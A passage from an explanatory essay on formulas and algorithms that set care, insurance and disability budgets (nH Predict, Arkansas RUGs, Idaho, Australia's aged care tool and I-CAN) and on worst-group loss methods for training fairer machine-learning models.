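*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, says that the share of requests for advance approval of care after a hospital stay that UnitedHealthcare refused rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. These figures exclude decisions to cut off care already under way. The company was also automating other parts of its reviews, so the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict alone. Minutes of an internal committee discussing a different model recorded faster reviews and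 more denials, which the committee attributed to evidence that the first reviewers had missed.

The investigators also found a January 2022 presentation in which a coordinator used nH Predict to determine a patient's "optimal" placement. UnitedHealth Group says that its physicians never relied on the tool to refuse requests for advance approval. It also says that coordinators have not used it in advance approvals since May 2023, which suggests that some did before then.

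In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the plaintiffs' claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let two contract claims proceed, which depend on whether the company kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. A win for the plaintiffs would show that UnitedHealth broke that promise, but it wouldn't establish how many days of care a patient who recovers slowly should get.

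The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (March 2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it, and whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions. The company does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The magistrate judge left the central question, whether the tool decided coverage, for later.

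UnitedHealth Group asked in its August *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026) to add a defense based on the filed rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices that a company has filed with a regulator. The court allowed this on September 1. Three days later, the company filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), which again denies the main allegations and notes that the court has not certified a class, so the case doesn't yet cover other patients.

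A trial is at least a year away. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a deadline of December 31, 2026 for the plaintiffs to request class certification and a trial-ready date of around December 6, 2027. Those dates may move later, because the same court's *Minute Entry* (2026) for the September 1 hearing directed both sides to propose extensions.

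### Which deadlines have a purpose

Accepting crip time is compatible with keeping deadlines. A surgeon may have only hours to restore blood flow to a leg before the tissue dies, however long the patient takes to answer questions. It is useful to ask of any deadline what would get worse if it were later, and for whom.

If a truck leaves a warehouse at five, workers have to pack its parcels by then. But the truck's departure doesn't explain why each worker should have to meet the same hourly quota. Suppose the warehouse requires an average of 95 parcels an hour, or 760 over an eight-hour shift. A worker with diabetes packs 100 an hour but spends 30 extra minutes checking her blood sugar and eating. She packs 750 parcels and misses the quota by ten, although she works faster than the required rate when she is at her bench. The warehouse could count only her time at the bench, or let her stay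 six minutes longer on days when the truck can wait.

Quotas based on coworkers' speeds are harder to justify. If a manager disciplines the slowest 5% of workers each month, someone will always miss the quota, even when every truck leaves full and on time.

American law gives slower workers some protection. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the ban on disability discrimination at work, says that employers don't have to lower production standards but may have to make changes that help a disabled worker meet them. Its 2002 guidance gives the example of an employer that fires a salesperson for low sales over a year in which she took five months of leave because of a disability. The commission considers this unlawful because the employer counted the months when she wasn't working. A 2021 California law requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and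 forbids quotas that prevent them from taking required breaks or using the bathroom. Workers who need more time than the standard breaks allow still have to ask for it.

Voice assistants have much shorter deadlines. They use *endpointing*, which means treating a silence of a certain length as a sign that the speaker has finished. Someone who stutters may pause for longer than that in the middle of a word, and the assistant then acts on an incomplete sentence. Tang and colleagues blame this partly on designers who optimize speech systems for fluency and speed.

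Suppose 99 of a voice assistant's 100 users never pause for more than half a second, and the other sometimes pauses for two seconds. Raising the time-out from half a second to two seconds adds 1.5 seconds to every request, or about 149 seconds if each of the 99 makes one. If being cut off delays the remaining user by 20 seconds, a designer who minimizes total delay will keep the short time-out. But the designer can give one person a longer time-out without slowing down anyone else, so these users aren't competing with each other as the patients who needed the same ventilator were. Apple has let Siri users choose a longer pause since 2022.

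Such changes can make a large difference. *Audio Preprocessing Effects on Stuttering Detection* (2026) cites work by Lea and colleagues, who surveyed 61 people who stutter and analyzed recordings from 91. After adjustments that included the time-out, their system cut people off 79.1% less often, and its word error rate, roughly the share of words it got wrong, fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. The speakers had not sped up, so much of the original failure came from settings the designers could change.

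The error rate probably still understates the problem. Tang and colleagues point out that some people who stutter sound fluent because they replace every word they are about to get stuck on. A system can transcribe their words perfectly and still not receive the request they wanted to make.

Setting a longer time-out also requires knowing in advance how long the speaker's pauses will be, but a stutter can vary from day to day. A button that the speaker presses when finished avoids this problem for people who can press one. Nursing facilities and insurers could similarly schedule some reviews for when a patient reaches a milestone, such as getting from bed to a chair without help, instead of when an average patient would have gone home.

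## Deciding care hours and disability budgets by formula

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict doesn't decide anyone's coverage, but several governments have openly used a formula to decide how much home care to pay for. An assessor asks a disabled or elderly person a fixed set of questions and records each answer as a code. Software uses the codes to place the person in a category, which has a set number of hours or dollars. Anyone who thinks the result is wrong can appeal.

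### From an interview to a number of hours

Dora has multiple sclerosis and needs two hours of help on a good day and six on a bad one. Half her days are bad, so she needs 28 hours a week on average. If the assessor visits on a good day and records what Dora can do then, the formula will use 14 hours a week. If the visit falls on a bad day, it will use 42. The assessor could ask about a typical week instead, but the form may have only one box for dressing and no code for a need that varies.

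Next, the software adds up the codes. Suppose a score below 10 brings 14 hours of care a week, 10 to 19 brings 28, and 20 or more brings 42. Someone who scores 20 then gets 14 more hours than someone who scores 19, though they may differ on only one answer, while people who score 10 and 19 get the same hours even though their answers differ much more.

On appeal, Dora can show that the assessor recorded a wrong answer. If the answers were all correct, she would have a much harder time arguing that 14 hours is too few, because the state has written the categories into its rules.

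The official goal is to meet people's needs, but agencies rarely measure how much need goes unmet. They can easily check whether people with the same answers get the same hours and whether the total stays within the budget. A formula that gave everyone 14 hours would be consistent, and its cost would be easy to control, however much help each person needed.

### Arkansas replaces its nurses' judgment

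The Arkansas Department of Human Services adopted a standard questionnaire called ArPath in 2013. At first it used ArPath only to decide who qualified for care at home, and nurses still chose the number of hours. In January 2016 the department began setting the hours with a formula called *Resource Utilization Groups* (RUGs). The department says it made the change because the federal Medicaid agency had approved the state's newly merged home care program on the understanding that Arkansas would use an objective tool.

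Researchers first developed Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) for nursing homes, to sort residents into groups that tend to use similar amounts of care. RUGs measure only how much care each group tends to use relative to the others, so a state still has to choose how many hours each group gets. If three groups tend to use care in the proportions 1, 2 and 3, the state could give them 10, 20 and 30 hours a week, or 7, 14 and 21. Both choices fit the research equally well, so a state could switch from the first to the second, cutting everyone's hours by 30%, and still truthfully describe its formula as scientific.

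The journalist Colin Lecher reported in *The Verge* in 2018 that the software used about 60 details from the interview, and that slightly different answers to a few questions could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month. In one case, an assessor recorded no "foot problems" for a person whose foot had been amputated, which was literally true but made the person look healthier.

The software also had mistakes that were clearly errors, whatever one thought home care was for, but it took a lawsuit to find them. The vendor had installed a version that ignored problems caused by diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which produced incorrect results for hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

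According to Justia's summary of *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, the plaintiffs alleged that the formula had cut their hours by an average of 43%. Bradley Ledgerwood's hours fell from 56 to 32, also a 43% drop. The average doesn't show how hours changed across the state, because people whose hours rose had no reason to sue.

The courts mostly ruled on how the state had announced the change. A federal case that began in Ledgerwood's name went to trial in October 2016 with another plaintiff, Ethel Jacobs. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for Jacobs on her claims about notice, but against her on her claim that the state had to set hours by standards that people could find out.

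Seven beneficiaries then sued in state court in January 2017. The judge temporarily stopped the department from reassessing them and cutting their hours under RUGs, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld his order. In May 2018 he barred the state from using RUGs to set anyone's hours, because its public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change. Neither court decided how many hours anyone needed, and the department remained free to adopt the same formula again with proper notice.

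Arkansas instead moved in 2019 to *Task and Hour Standards*, which assign minutes to tasks such as bathing and dressing according to how much help someone needs, then multiply by how often they do each task in a week. The resulting hours are easier to dispute, since a person can point to a task that takes longer than the state allows. The standards can still disadvantage people whose care takes longer. If the standard allows 30 minutes for a daily bath and someone's bath takes 50, they will be 2 hours and 20 minutes short every week on bathing alone.

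A separate federal suit, *Elder v. Gillespie*, sought damages from state officials for failing to give people adequate notice of the cuts. It settled in 2023, so it did not test the formula either.

### Idaho's data in court

Idaho used a statistical formula to set budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. After the state changed the formula in 2011, many people's budgets fell sharply. When they asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the court made the state disclose the formula.

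The state had built the formula from the records of people already in the program, but had thrown out about two-thirds of those records because of errors and missing information. In March 2016 Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the resulting budgets were so unreliable that they violated the constitutional right to due process. An appeal couldn't make up for this if the person appealing couldn't see how the state had calculated the budget.

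Winmill's ruling gave Idaho a reason to change the formula itself, whereas Arkansas could have satisfied its judges with a better announcement. Idaho settled in January 2017 and agreed to develop a new method. But the ruling was about the quality of the evidence, not the choice to predict past spending. A state that fitted the same kind of formula to complete and accurate spending records might well have won, even if those records showed what it had spent on disabled people when it was spending too little.

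### Eight levels of home care

Outsiders can examine less of Australia's formula for older people. Since November 1, 2025, the *Integrated Assessment Tool* has set the funding for people who join Support at Home, the national home care program. The national audit office (ANAO) notes in *Aged care single assessment system* that the tool is a rules-based algorithm, which means that people wrote its rules instead of training it on data.

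According to Open Forum's *Australia’s aged care algorithm comes under fire*, the algorithm's designers could have tested those rules by assessing a large number of people, recording what care they turned out to need, and checking whether that care led to good results. The article found no public evidence that anyone had done so. Instead, experts estimated how much support should go with each set of answers.

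The algorithm assigns each person to one of eight levels. These were the annual budgets for each level when the program began, in Australian dollars, with the share someone would lose if placed one level too low.

| Level | Annual budget | Loss if placed one level lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A$10,731 | – |
| 2 | A$16,034 | 33% |
| 3 | A$21,966 | 27% |
| 4 | A$29,696 | 26% |
| 5 | A$39,697 | 25% |
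| 6 | A$48,114 | 17% |
| 7 | A$58,148 | 17% |
| 8 | A$78,106 | 26% |

Small errors in scoring can therefore matter a lot to people near a boundary. The tool combines 11 established questionnaires, and Open Forum warns that their errors compound. This is only partly right, because the errors partly cancel if one questionnaire overstates a person's needs and another understates them. The problem is more serious when someone understates their needs throughout the interview, since all the errors are then in the same direction.

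Assessors told the Inspector-General of Aged Care, the official who oversees the aged care system, that older people often play down how much help they need. She reported this in *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a July submission to a Senate committee. An assessor in the room might notice bruises from a fall or an empty refrigerator. But the health department told senators that about 24% of assessments took place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

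Assessors can type what they notice into free text fields, but the algorithm doesn't use these notes. Officials said the notes still help the assessor write a support plan. But by then the algorithm has already set the budget that the plan must fit.

The Inspector-General also objects that the algorithm gives too much weight at the start to physical tasks such as showering and dressing, and only later takes account of conditions such as dementia. Someone who can physically take a shower may count as independent even if they would scald themselves without supervision.

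A simplified version shows why the order matters. Suppose an algorithm first uses physical ability to assign people to levels 1–4 or 5–8, then uses memory and judgment to choose a level within that range. A physically fit person with severe dementia could never get above level 4, however many hours of supervision they needed. Accurate answers about memory and judgment wouldn't help, because the algorithm would use them only after setting the range. An algorithm that added both kinds of need before choosing a range could give the same person level 7 from the same interview.

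In the Inspector-General's view, the tool should first identify which services a person needs and what they would cost. Instead, it assigns a level, and the person has to fit their care to the funding that comes with it. She describes the program as increasingly focused on managing demand and rationing finite resources, though she accepts that the government introduced many of its features for legitimate reasons.

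### Why the government wanted consistency

The department has a serious case for using a formula. Its officials told senators that under the old system, people with similar clinical needs often got very different results depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved the highest of the four old funding levels for about 20–25% of people nationally, but for as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in residents' age and health seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

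Officials also pointed to A$4 billion in unspent funds as a sign that some people had received more than they needed. This is weaker evidence, because people may leave money unspent when they are saving for an emergency or can't find a care worker.

Assessors' disagreements harm disabled people too. Suppose someone needs 20 hours of care a week. A formula gives them 20, while nurses give 20 on average but are typically 5 hours too high or too low, so this person is better off with the formula. Suppose another person walks well but has dementia and needs 30 hours. The same formula gives 14 hours to them and to everyone like them. A nurse who is 5 hours off would do much less harm.

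A formula can be more accurate for most people and still be far worse for people with unusual combinations of needs. Smaller differences between assessors won't reveal this, because the formula is wrong about these people in the same way every time.

### How urgent a person can be

A second algorithm decides how quickly people get their funding. The Inspector-General lists the points that count toward a person's priority.

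| Circumstance | Points |
|---|---|
| Urgent need for home support | 2 |
| Lives alone | 1 |
| Has a cognitive impairment | 1 |
| Is Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander | 1 |
| Is homeless or at risk of homelessness | 1 |
| Lives in a small rural town or remote area and has waited over six months | 1 |

Someone needs 5 points to count as "urgent" and 4 to count as "high" priority. A city resident who is neither Indigenous nor at risk of homelessness can get at most 4 points, so the algorithm can't classify them as urgent even if they have dementia, live alone and need help urgently.

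In June 2026 the government made an exception for motor neurone disease, which can destroy the ability to move, swallow and breathe within a few years. Anyone with that diagnosis gets 5 points, but someone declining just as fast from another illness still has to collect points for living alone or having nowhere to live.

At the end of 2025, only 129 of the 131,366 people waiting for ongoing care counted as urgent. Urgent cases are supposed to get care within a month. The estimated wait was 6–7 months for medium priority and 7–8 months for standard, the lowest category. The Inspector-General points out that tighter criteria for urgency allow the government to take longer to release places. The number of urgent cases may therefore partly depend on how much care is available, not only on how many people need it quickly.

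The whole process takes much longer than these targets suggest, because people first wait for an assessment. The median time from application to the start of ongoing services was 347 days. A correct assessment may be out of date by then if the person's condition has worsened.

Some people start with 60% of their budget while they wait for the rest. A person assessed at level 4 gets money at a rate of A$17,818 a year, which is less than the full budget for level 3. These people wait another ten weeks on average for full funding, and the government doesn't pay the difference afterward. Anyone who compared only the levels the algorithm assigned would miss this loss.

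### Removing the override

Assessors using the trial versions of the tool had an *override*, the power to replace its result in an individual case. In the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, the government decided to remove this power, and since November 2025 the law has forbidden assessors from changing the level the algorithm assigns.

An official said the remaining human decision was to confirm that the information is accurate and run the algorithm. Lynda Henderson, who helped design the tool, said she felt "fury" that it had been turned into a prescriptive algorithm.

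Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, reports 989 requests for review in about seven months after the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. The monthly rate therefore rose roughly tenfold, though some of the increase may reflect publicity or other changes in the new program.

By early June, the department had completed 606 requests. Reviewers upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132, while people withdrew 215 requests and another 102 had no legal standing. The decisions changed or set aside were 59% of those that reviewers upheld, changed or set aside, and 22% of all completed requests.

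As with the appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers, neither figure is an error rate. More than 200,000 people had assessments in 2024–25, and if assessments continued at that pace, fewer than one in a hundred led to a request for review. Many people who didn't request one may not know why they got their level, or may be too ill to challenge it. A review also seems better suited to correcting a wrong answer than to correcting a rule that gives a correct answer too little weight.

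The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, published a report on the tool on October 26. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that his office found the department had administered the tool unreasonably. The public couldn't tell how answers led to results, and the report called the tool a "technological black box".

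It also found that the department had not followed two recommendations from the inquiry into *Robodebt*, an unlawful scheme that charged welfare recipients with false debts by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. One was for plain-language explanations, a route to review and public access to algorithms, and the other was for a body to audit automated decisions. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) had also called for transparency, review and human oversight.

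The department replied that it had run 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and had used results from more than 200,000 later assessments to adjust the algorithm. The Ombudsman's office answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier laws. They may have shown that assessors could use the questions, but not that the final budgets were right. The department published information about the algorithm on October 6, but it wasn't yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

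The Ombudsman recommended letting officials substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. But the investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how often they were wrong. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the same people's results with and without an override, so the best evidence for restoring the override is the design of the algorithm and the cases that reviewers changed.

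### What an override would cost

On July 2, the Senate passed a bill to restore the override, with only the governing Labor Party opposed. *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that the aged care minister, Sam Rae, said the bill would cost A$6–11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls both claims unsubstantiated.

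An override could raise spending, but some of that spending would correct the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose the algorithm puts 100 people at level 4, and five of them really need level 6. Assessors who can override it raise four of the five to level 6, which costs about A$74,000 a year. They also mistakenly raise ten of the others to level 5, which costs A$100,000. The total is A$174,000, but the first A$74,000 pays for care that the program was supposed to provide. A cost estimate has to separate the two amounts to show whether the override is wasteful.

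Under a fixed budget, the other A$100,000 could have paid for someone still waiting. The case for an override is therefore stronger if assessors are good at recognizing people whose budgets the algorithm gets wrong than if they mostly raise the budgets of people who argue well. The large differences between regions under the old system are a reason for caution.

Rae offered an escalation pathway instead. An assessment official who thinks the tool has missed someone's needs could refer the case to the head of the health department, who could use their own discretion. He expected this to apply to a small number of people. The Older Persons Advocacy Network called the plan "a sensible approach" but wanted details about appeals. The Inspector-General thought it fell well short of an independent clinical decision. The department whose head would decide these cases also manages the program's budget.

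The government expects the pathway to begin in January 2027 and plans to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year. In late November, a Senate committee's interim report called for immediate legislation to let human assessors override the tool, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026). The committee also wants the government to review what older people pay toward their care, according to Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026). These payments can leave someone unable to afford care even when the algorithm has assigned the right level.

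### I-CAN and the disability scheme

Australia plans a similar change for younger disabled people. The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for people with permanent and significant disabilities, most of whom join before they turn 65. Planners have traditionally decided which supports are "reasonable and necessary" for each person, often after reading reports from therapists and doctors.

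A 2024 law allowed the scheme to base budgets on a standard assessment of support needs instead. In September 2025 the agency that runs the scheme chose version 6 of the Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs, or *I-CAN*. A trained assessor talks with the person, usually for about three hours, and rates how often they need help, and how much, in areas such as self-care, mobility and communication. A set of rules then turns the results into a budget.

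Deciding budgets by formula could help people whom the present system treats badly. Therapists' reports can cost thousands of dollars, so a person with money can assemble better evidence than a poorer person with the same impairment. Planners may also read the same reports differently. People with Disability Australia, a national organization run by disabled people, at first gave I-CAN a cautious welcome. I-CAN rates the support a person needs, which is closer to what many disability advocates want than counting diagnoses.

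The harder step is turning the ratings into money. Suppose two people both need full help to get out of bed every day and receive identical ratings. One worker can lift the first person safely, but the second person needs two workers. A formula that uses only the ratings will give them the same budget, although the second person's help costs twice as much. Finding this problem would require comparing the budgets with what adequate support costs, because research showing that assessors rate people consistently wouldn't reveal it.

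Weisenberger reported in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?* (September 2026) that the planned funding algorithm had been neither validated nor approved by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medical devices. Approval would not by itself show that the budgets were large enough. Researchers have studied I-CAN for longer as a way of describing support needs, but setting budgets is a different use.

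A long interview can also mislead assessors about people whose condition fluctuates. Emerge Australia's *Submission on NDIS Access Changes* (2026) describes this problem for people with long COVID and ME/CFS, an illness that causes severe exhaustion. Many of them get worse hours or days after even minor exertion. An assessor may see someone talk clearly for three hours but not see them spend the next week in bed because of the effort. The submission is about access to the scheme, but the same mistake could lower the budget of someone already in it.

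The government has been open about wanting to control costs. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Reforms Consultation Hub* (2026) warns that the scheme is growing far faster than any comparable program and lists "slowing rapid costs increases" among the four pillars of its plan. The concern about costs is legitimate, since a scheme that lost public support could help fewer people. But it also gives the government a reason to lower the amount attached to each rating. If it did, a person would get less even if they agreed with every rating they received.

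Parliament passed another law on August 19, 2026. According to the scheme's own summary, NDIS (2026), people who want a new plan before their scheduled reassessment must now show a significant and ongoing change in their needs or circumstances. The agency has 90 days to decide whether to reassess them. People can still ask for short-term or urgent changes by another route. Someone like Dora might need that route because her relapse might be over before the 90 days are up.

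The new budgets were not among the changes that took effect immediately. The government originally planned to start moving people aged 16 and over to the new planning system in mid-2026, but it was still consulting on updated planning rules this year. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many people fear "robo-planning", in which a computer-guided tool effectively writes the budget after the assessment.

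Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to amend the new computer-generated plans. On appeal, the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can currently change a person's plan, would be able to order another assessment but not restore the funding. A new assessment could correct a rating made on an unusually good day, but it would not help the person who needs two workers to get out of bed, because an accurate second assessment would lead to the same budget.

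## Training on the average case

People wrote the rules of Australia's care algorithms, so a critic can at least point to a rule and dispute it. When a system learns from examples, its designers choose a *loss*, a measure of how bad each mistake is, and training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Each group of people then counts toward that average in proportion to its share of the examples.

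Suppose a benefits office wants software that understands callers. Of 10,000 callers, 200 have a speech impairment. The office can choose between two models.

| | Errors among 9,800 other callers | Errors among 200 callers with a speech impairment | Average error | Worst group's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 98 (1%) | 60 (30%) | 1.58% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 196 (2%) | 10 (5%) | 2.06% | 5% |

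An office that chooses by average error will pick model 1, while one that chooses by *worst-group loss*, the error rate of the group a model serves worst, will pick model 2. Switching from model 1 to model 2 prevents 50 errors in the small group and causes 98 in the large one. The switch is therefore worthwhile if an error in the small group is at least about twice as bad. It could easily be that bad, since a caller who is misunderstood once because of a noisy line can try again, while someone whose speech the software can't handle may never get through.

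The choice also depends on the group's size. If 4% of callers had a speech impairment, model 2 would have the lower average error, even though neither model's performance for any caller would have changed. A group's share of the training data may not match its share of the population. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives the example of medical data, where a group's weight depends on how often doctors happened to order a particular combination of tests.

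A model can also shrink the group it serves badly. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) simulated a service whose users tend to leave when it makes mistakes, and which retrains on the data of those who stay. Two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but chance differences grew until one group had almost disappeared from the data. If callers left model 1 in proportion to its errors each month and nobody new joined, fewer than 3 of the 200 callers with a speech impairment would remain after a year. The average error would fall from 1.58% to about 1.01%, so the office would record an improvement.

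### A wheelchair moving backward

Collecting more data about the people a model serves badly is the usual advice, but it can fail. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto, gives an example in *We Count*, a talk about machine learning. In 2015, she says, she tested models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections by showing them a friend who propels her wheelchair backward, effectively but erratically. Every model would have sent the vehicle ahead and run the friend over. The developers told Treviranus to come back once they had trained the models on more examples of people in wheelchairs. When she did, the models gave the same result "with greater confidence".

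Treviranus told the story again in the This is HCD podcast episode *Dr. Jutta Treviranus* (2026), this time dating the test to 2013. She added that some developers had oversampled the wheelchair data, and that even people in the street think her friend has lost control and try to push her back to the curb. She called the story an anecdote that others have sometimes retold inaccurately.

In the talk and the podcast, the models wrongly predicted that a person in a wheelchair would move forward. Some retellings change this account. DREDF calls the story "anecdotal evidence" but adds that the system failed to recognize the friend as a person. *Toward A Taxonomy of Algorithmic Harms for Disability* (Wang, Kameswaran and Kacorri, 2025) cites Treviranus for the statement that "simulations have shown" that vehicles may not recognize wheelchair users as pedestrians.

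The story is one person's recollection of an informal test. Neither account names the models or gives their confidence scores, so the story can't show how often such systems failed then, let alone now. But the failure she describes is plausible, and simple arithmetic can reproduce it.

Suppose a model uses recordings of wheelchair users to estimate the chance that a wheelchair will move forward. To avoid certainty, it uses a standard method, adding one imaginary forward case and one imaginary backward case to the data. After 10 recordings, all of people moving forward, its estimate is 11/12, or 92%. After 1,000, it is 1,001/1,002, or 99.9%. The extra data improve the model's predictions for most wheelchair users but make it more dangerous to someone who travels backward. Oversampling doesn't help if it only adds copies of recordings of people moving forward.

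More recordings of people moving backward would help, as would giving the model each person's direction of movement over the past second. The designers could also change how the vehicle acts on its prediction. If there is a 0.1% chance that the wheelchair is about to enter the vehicle's path, and a collision is 100,000 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, proceeding is on average about 100 times as bad as stopping. The vehicle should stop even though the model gives a 99.9% probability that the path will stay clear. A loss that treats every wrong prediction as equally bad doesn't account for this difference in harm.

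Treviranus (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) vs. Difference*, argues more broadly that even with "full and fair proportional representation" in the data, a system will favor the average, because disabled people differ from one another as well as from everyone else. This is true of the benefits office, where callers with a speech impairment make up 2% of the data, the same as their share of callers, and model 1 still has the lower average error. The argument is too strong as a claim about all statistical learning, since a model can learn to treat unusual inputs differently, as model 2 does.

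In the talk, Treviranus describes one of her early experiments, the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts off the top of the bell curve so that people at the edges have more influence on the model. If the benefits office discarded half of its recordings of callers without a speech impairment, the group with one would rise to 3.9% of the data, just enough to give model 2 the lower average error.

### Training for the worst-served group

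Designers can also minimize worst-group loss directly. This amounts to preparing for an opponent who sees the finished model and then chooses the mix of people who will use it, in order to make the model look bad. The opponent would choose only members of the group the model serves worst, so the designer trains the model to make that group's loss as low as possible. In practice, the training program tracks each group's loss and gives more weight to groups with higher losses.

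Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues tested this method in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). One task was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities. The smallest group, blond men, made up 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs. These were the results on new photographs.

| Training goal | Settings | Average accuracy | Worst group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
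| Lowest average loss | Default | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Lowest worst-group loss | Default | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Lowest average loss | Strong penalty | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Lowest worst-group loss | Strong penalty | 93.5% | 86.7% |

With default settings, changing the goal made no difference to the worst-served group, whose photographs the model classified correctly less than half the time. The model had fitted its training photographs almost perfectly, including those of the smallest group, so there was almost no loss left to reduce under either goal. The strong penalty discouraged the model from fitting every photograph, so it made some errors in training, and the goal determined how those errors were distributed among the groups.

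The last two rows come close to a clean test of the objective claim, because the researchers changed the goal but used the same photographs. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by 49 percentage points, while average accuracy fell by 2.3 points. Hair color matters much less than care, but the experiment shows that changing the goal alone can have a very large effect.

Worst-group training has the same weakness as leximin. Suppose poor phone lines mean that no model can get below 29% error for callers with a speech impairment. A model that misunderstands 29% of them and 25% of everyone else would have a lower worst-group loss than model 1, even though it would misunderstand 2 fewer callers with a speech impairment and 2,352 more of the other callers. One remedy is to compare each group's error with the lowest error achievable for that group. Model 1 would then be one percentage point from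 the best possible result for callers with a speech impairment, while its rival would be 24 points from the best result for everyone else.

The method also requires every training example to be labeled with its group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that these labels are often unavailable, so someone may have to add them by hand.

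Researchers have tried to protect small groups without using group labels. In Hashimoto and colleagues' method, the designer specifies only the size of the smallest group to protect, and training gives extra weight to examples with high losses. The model has to perform well for any population within a certain distance of the real one. If the smallest group's share is α, that distance is (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a group of 10% and 2,401 for a group of 2%. Protecting very small groups therefore means preparing for much more extreme populations, many of which will never exist.

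A simpler method, called Just Train Twice, trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with extra copies of them. Callers with a speech impairment account for 60 of model 1's 158 mistakes, so their examples would make up 38% of the extra copies instead of 2%, even though nobody had labeled which callers have an impairment.

However, the office still has to choose between the finished models. Without group labels, it would see only that one made 158 mistakes and the other 206, and it would choose the first. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out that Just Train Twice and similar methods have relied on group labels to make this choice. They also prove that a group left out of worst-group training may gain nothing or do worse than under ordinary training, though this won't happen to every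 omitted group.

They measured these gaps in medical data. On a set of intensive care records, ordinary training produced 80.0% accuracy on average and 72.1% for the worst-served group. On an international registry of heart patients, the figures were 95.1% and 93.3%. Their own method finds patterns in a trained model's errors and learns a small correction for them. Without group labels, it raised the worst group's accuracy by 6.1 percentage points on the first data set and 0.9 on the second. Some other methods, including Just Train Twice, did substantially worse than ordinary training on the heart data when they had no group labels. The intensive care groups combined race and gender, and the heart groups combined age and gender, so these gaps don't show how well the models served disabled patients.

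### Why disability is hard to label

Dividing people by disability is harder than these experiments suggest. In the podcast, Treviranus says the only thing disabled people have in common in the data is their distance from the average. Even a narrow category such as blindness includes people who have never seen and people who lost their sight last year, and the two groups may need different things from the same software.

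A group's error rate can therefore hide someone whom the system always fails. Model 2 makes 10 errors among the 200 callers with a speech impairment. Those errors might be spread across the group or all fall on 10 people who speak through a device that the model can't recognize. Worst-group loss is 5% in both cases, but in the second the error rate for those 10 people is 100%.

Smaller groups would reveal the problem if the office knew how to define them. But ten yes-or-no traits produce 1,024 possible groups, more than five for each of the 200 callers. Estimates also become less reliable as groups shrink. If a model misunderstands one person in a group of 10, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.

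Many disabled people also have good reasons not to identify themselves. Suppose only 100 of the 200 callers tell the office about their speech impairment. The model makes 5 errors among them and 30 among the other 100, whose speech is harder to understand. The office will measure a 5% error rate for the group. It will count the other 30 errors in the results for everyone else, where they add only about 0.3 percentage points to the error rate.

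Asking everyone to disclose more would expose them to other risks. Treviranus notes that removing names from a data set doesn't protect someone whose needs are so unusual that they identify her. Labels also go out of date, because someone who speaks clearly in the morning may slur her words by evening.

An office can avoid some of these problems by recording what goes wrong instead of who has which disability. For example, it could count callers who hang up after three failed attempts and listen to a sample of those calls. This would reveal failures affecting people who had never disclosed a disability, though it would miss anyone who had stopped calling.

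### Would equal accuracy be enough?

In *What is the Point of Fairness?*, Bennett and Keyes (2019) argue that closing accuracy gaps can leave more serious harms in place. They describe the usual test of fairness as whether cases that differ only in disability get the same result. In their view, this treats injustice as a flaw in how the system was built and leaves aside who has power over whom.

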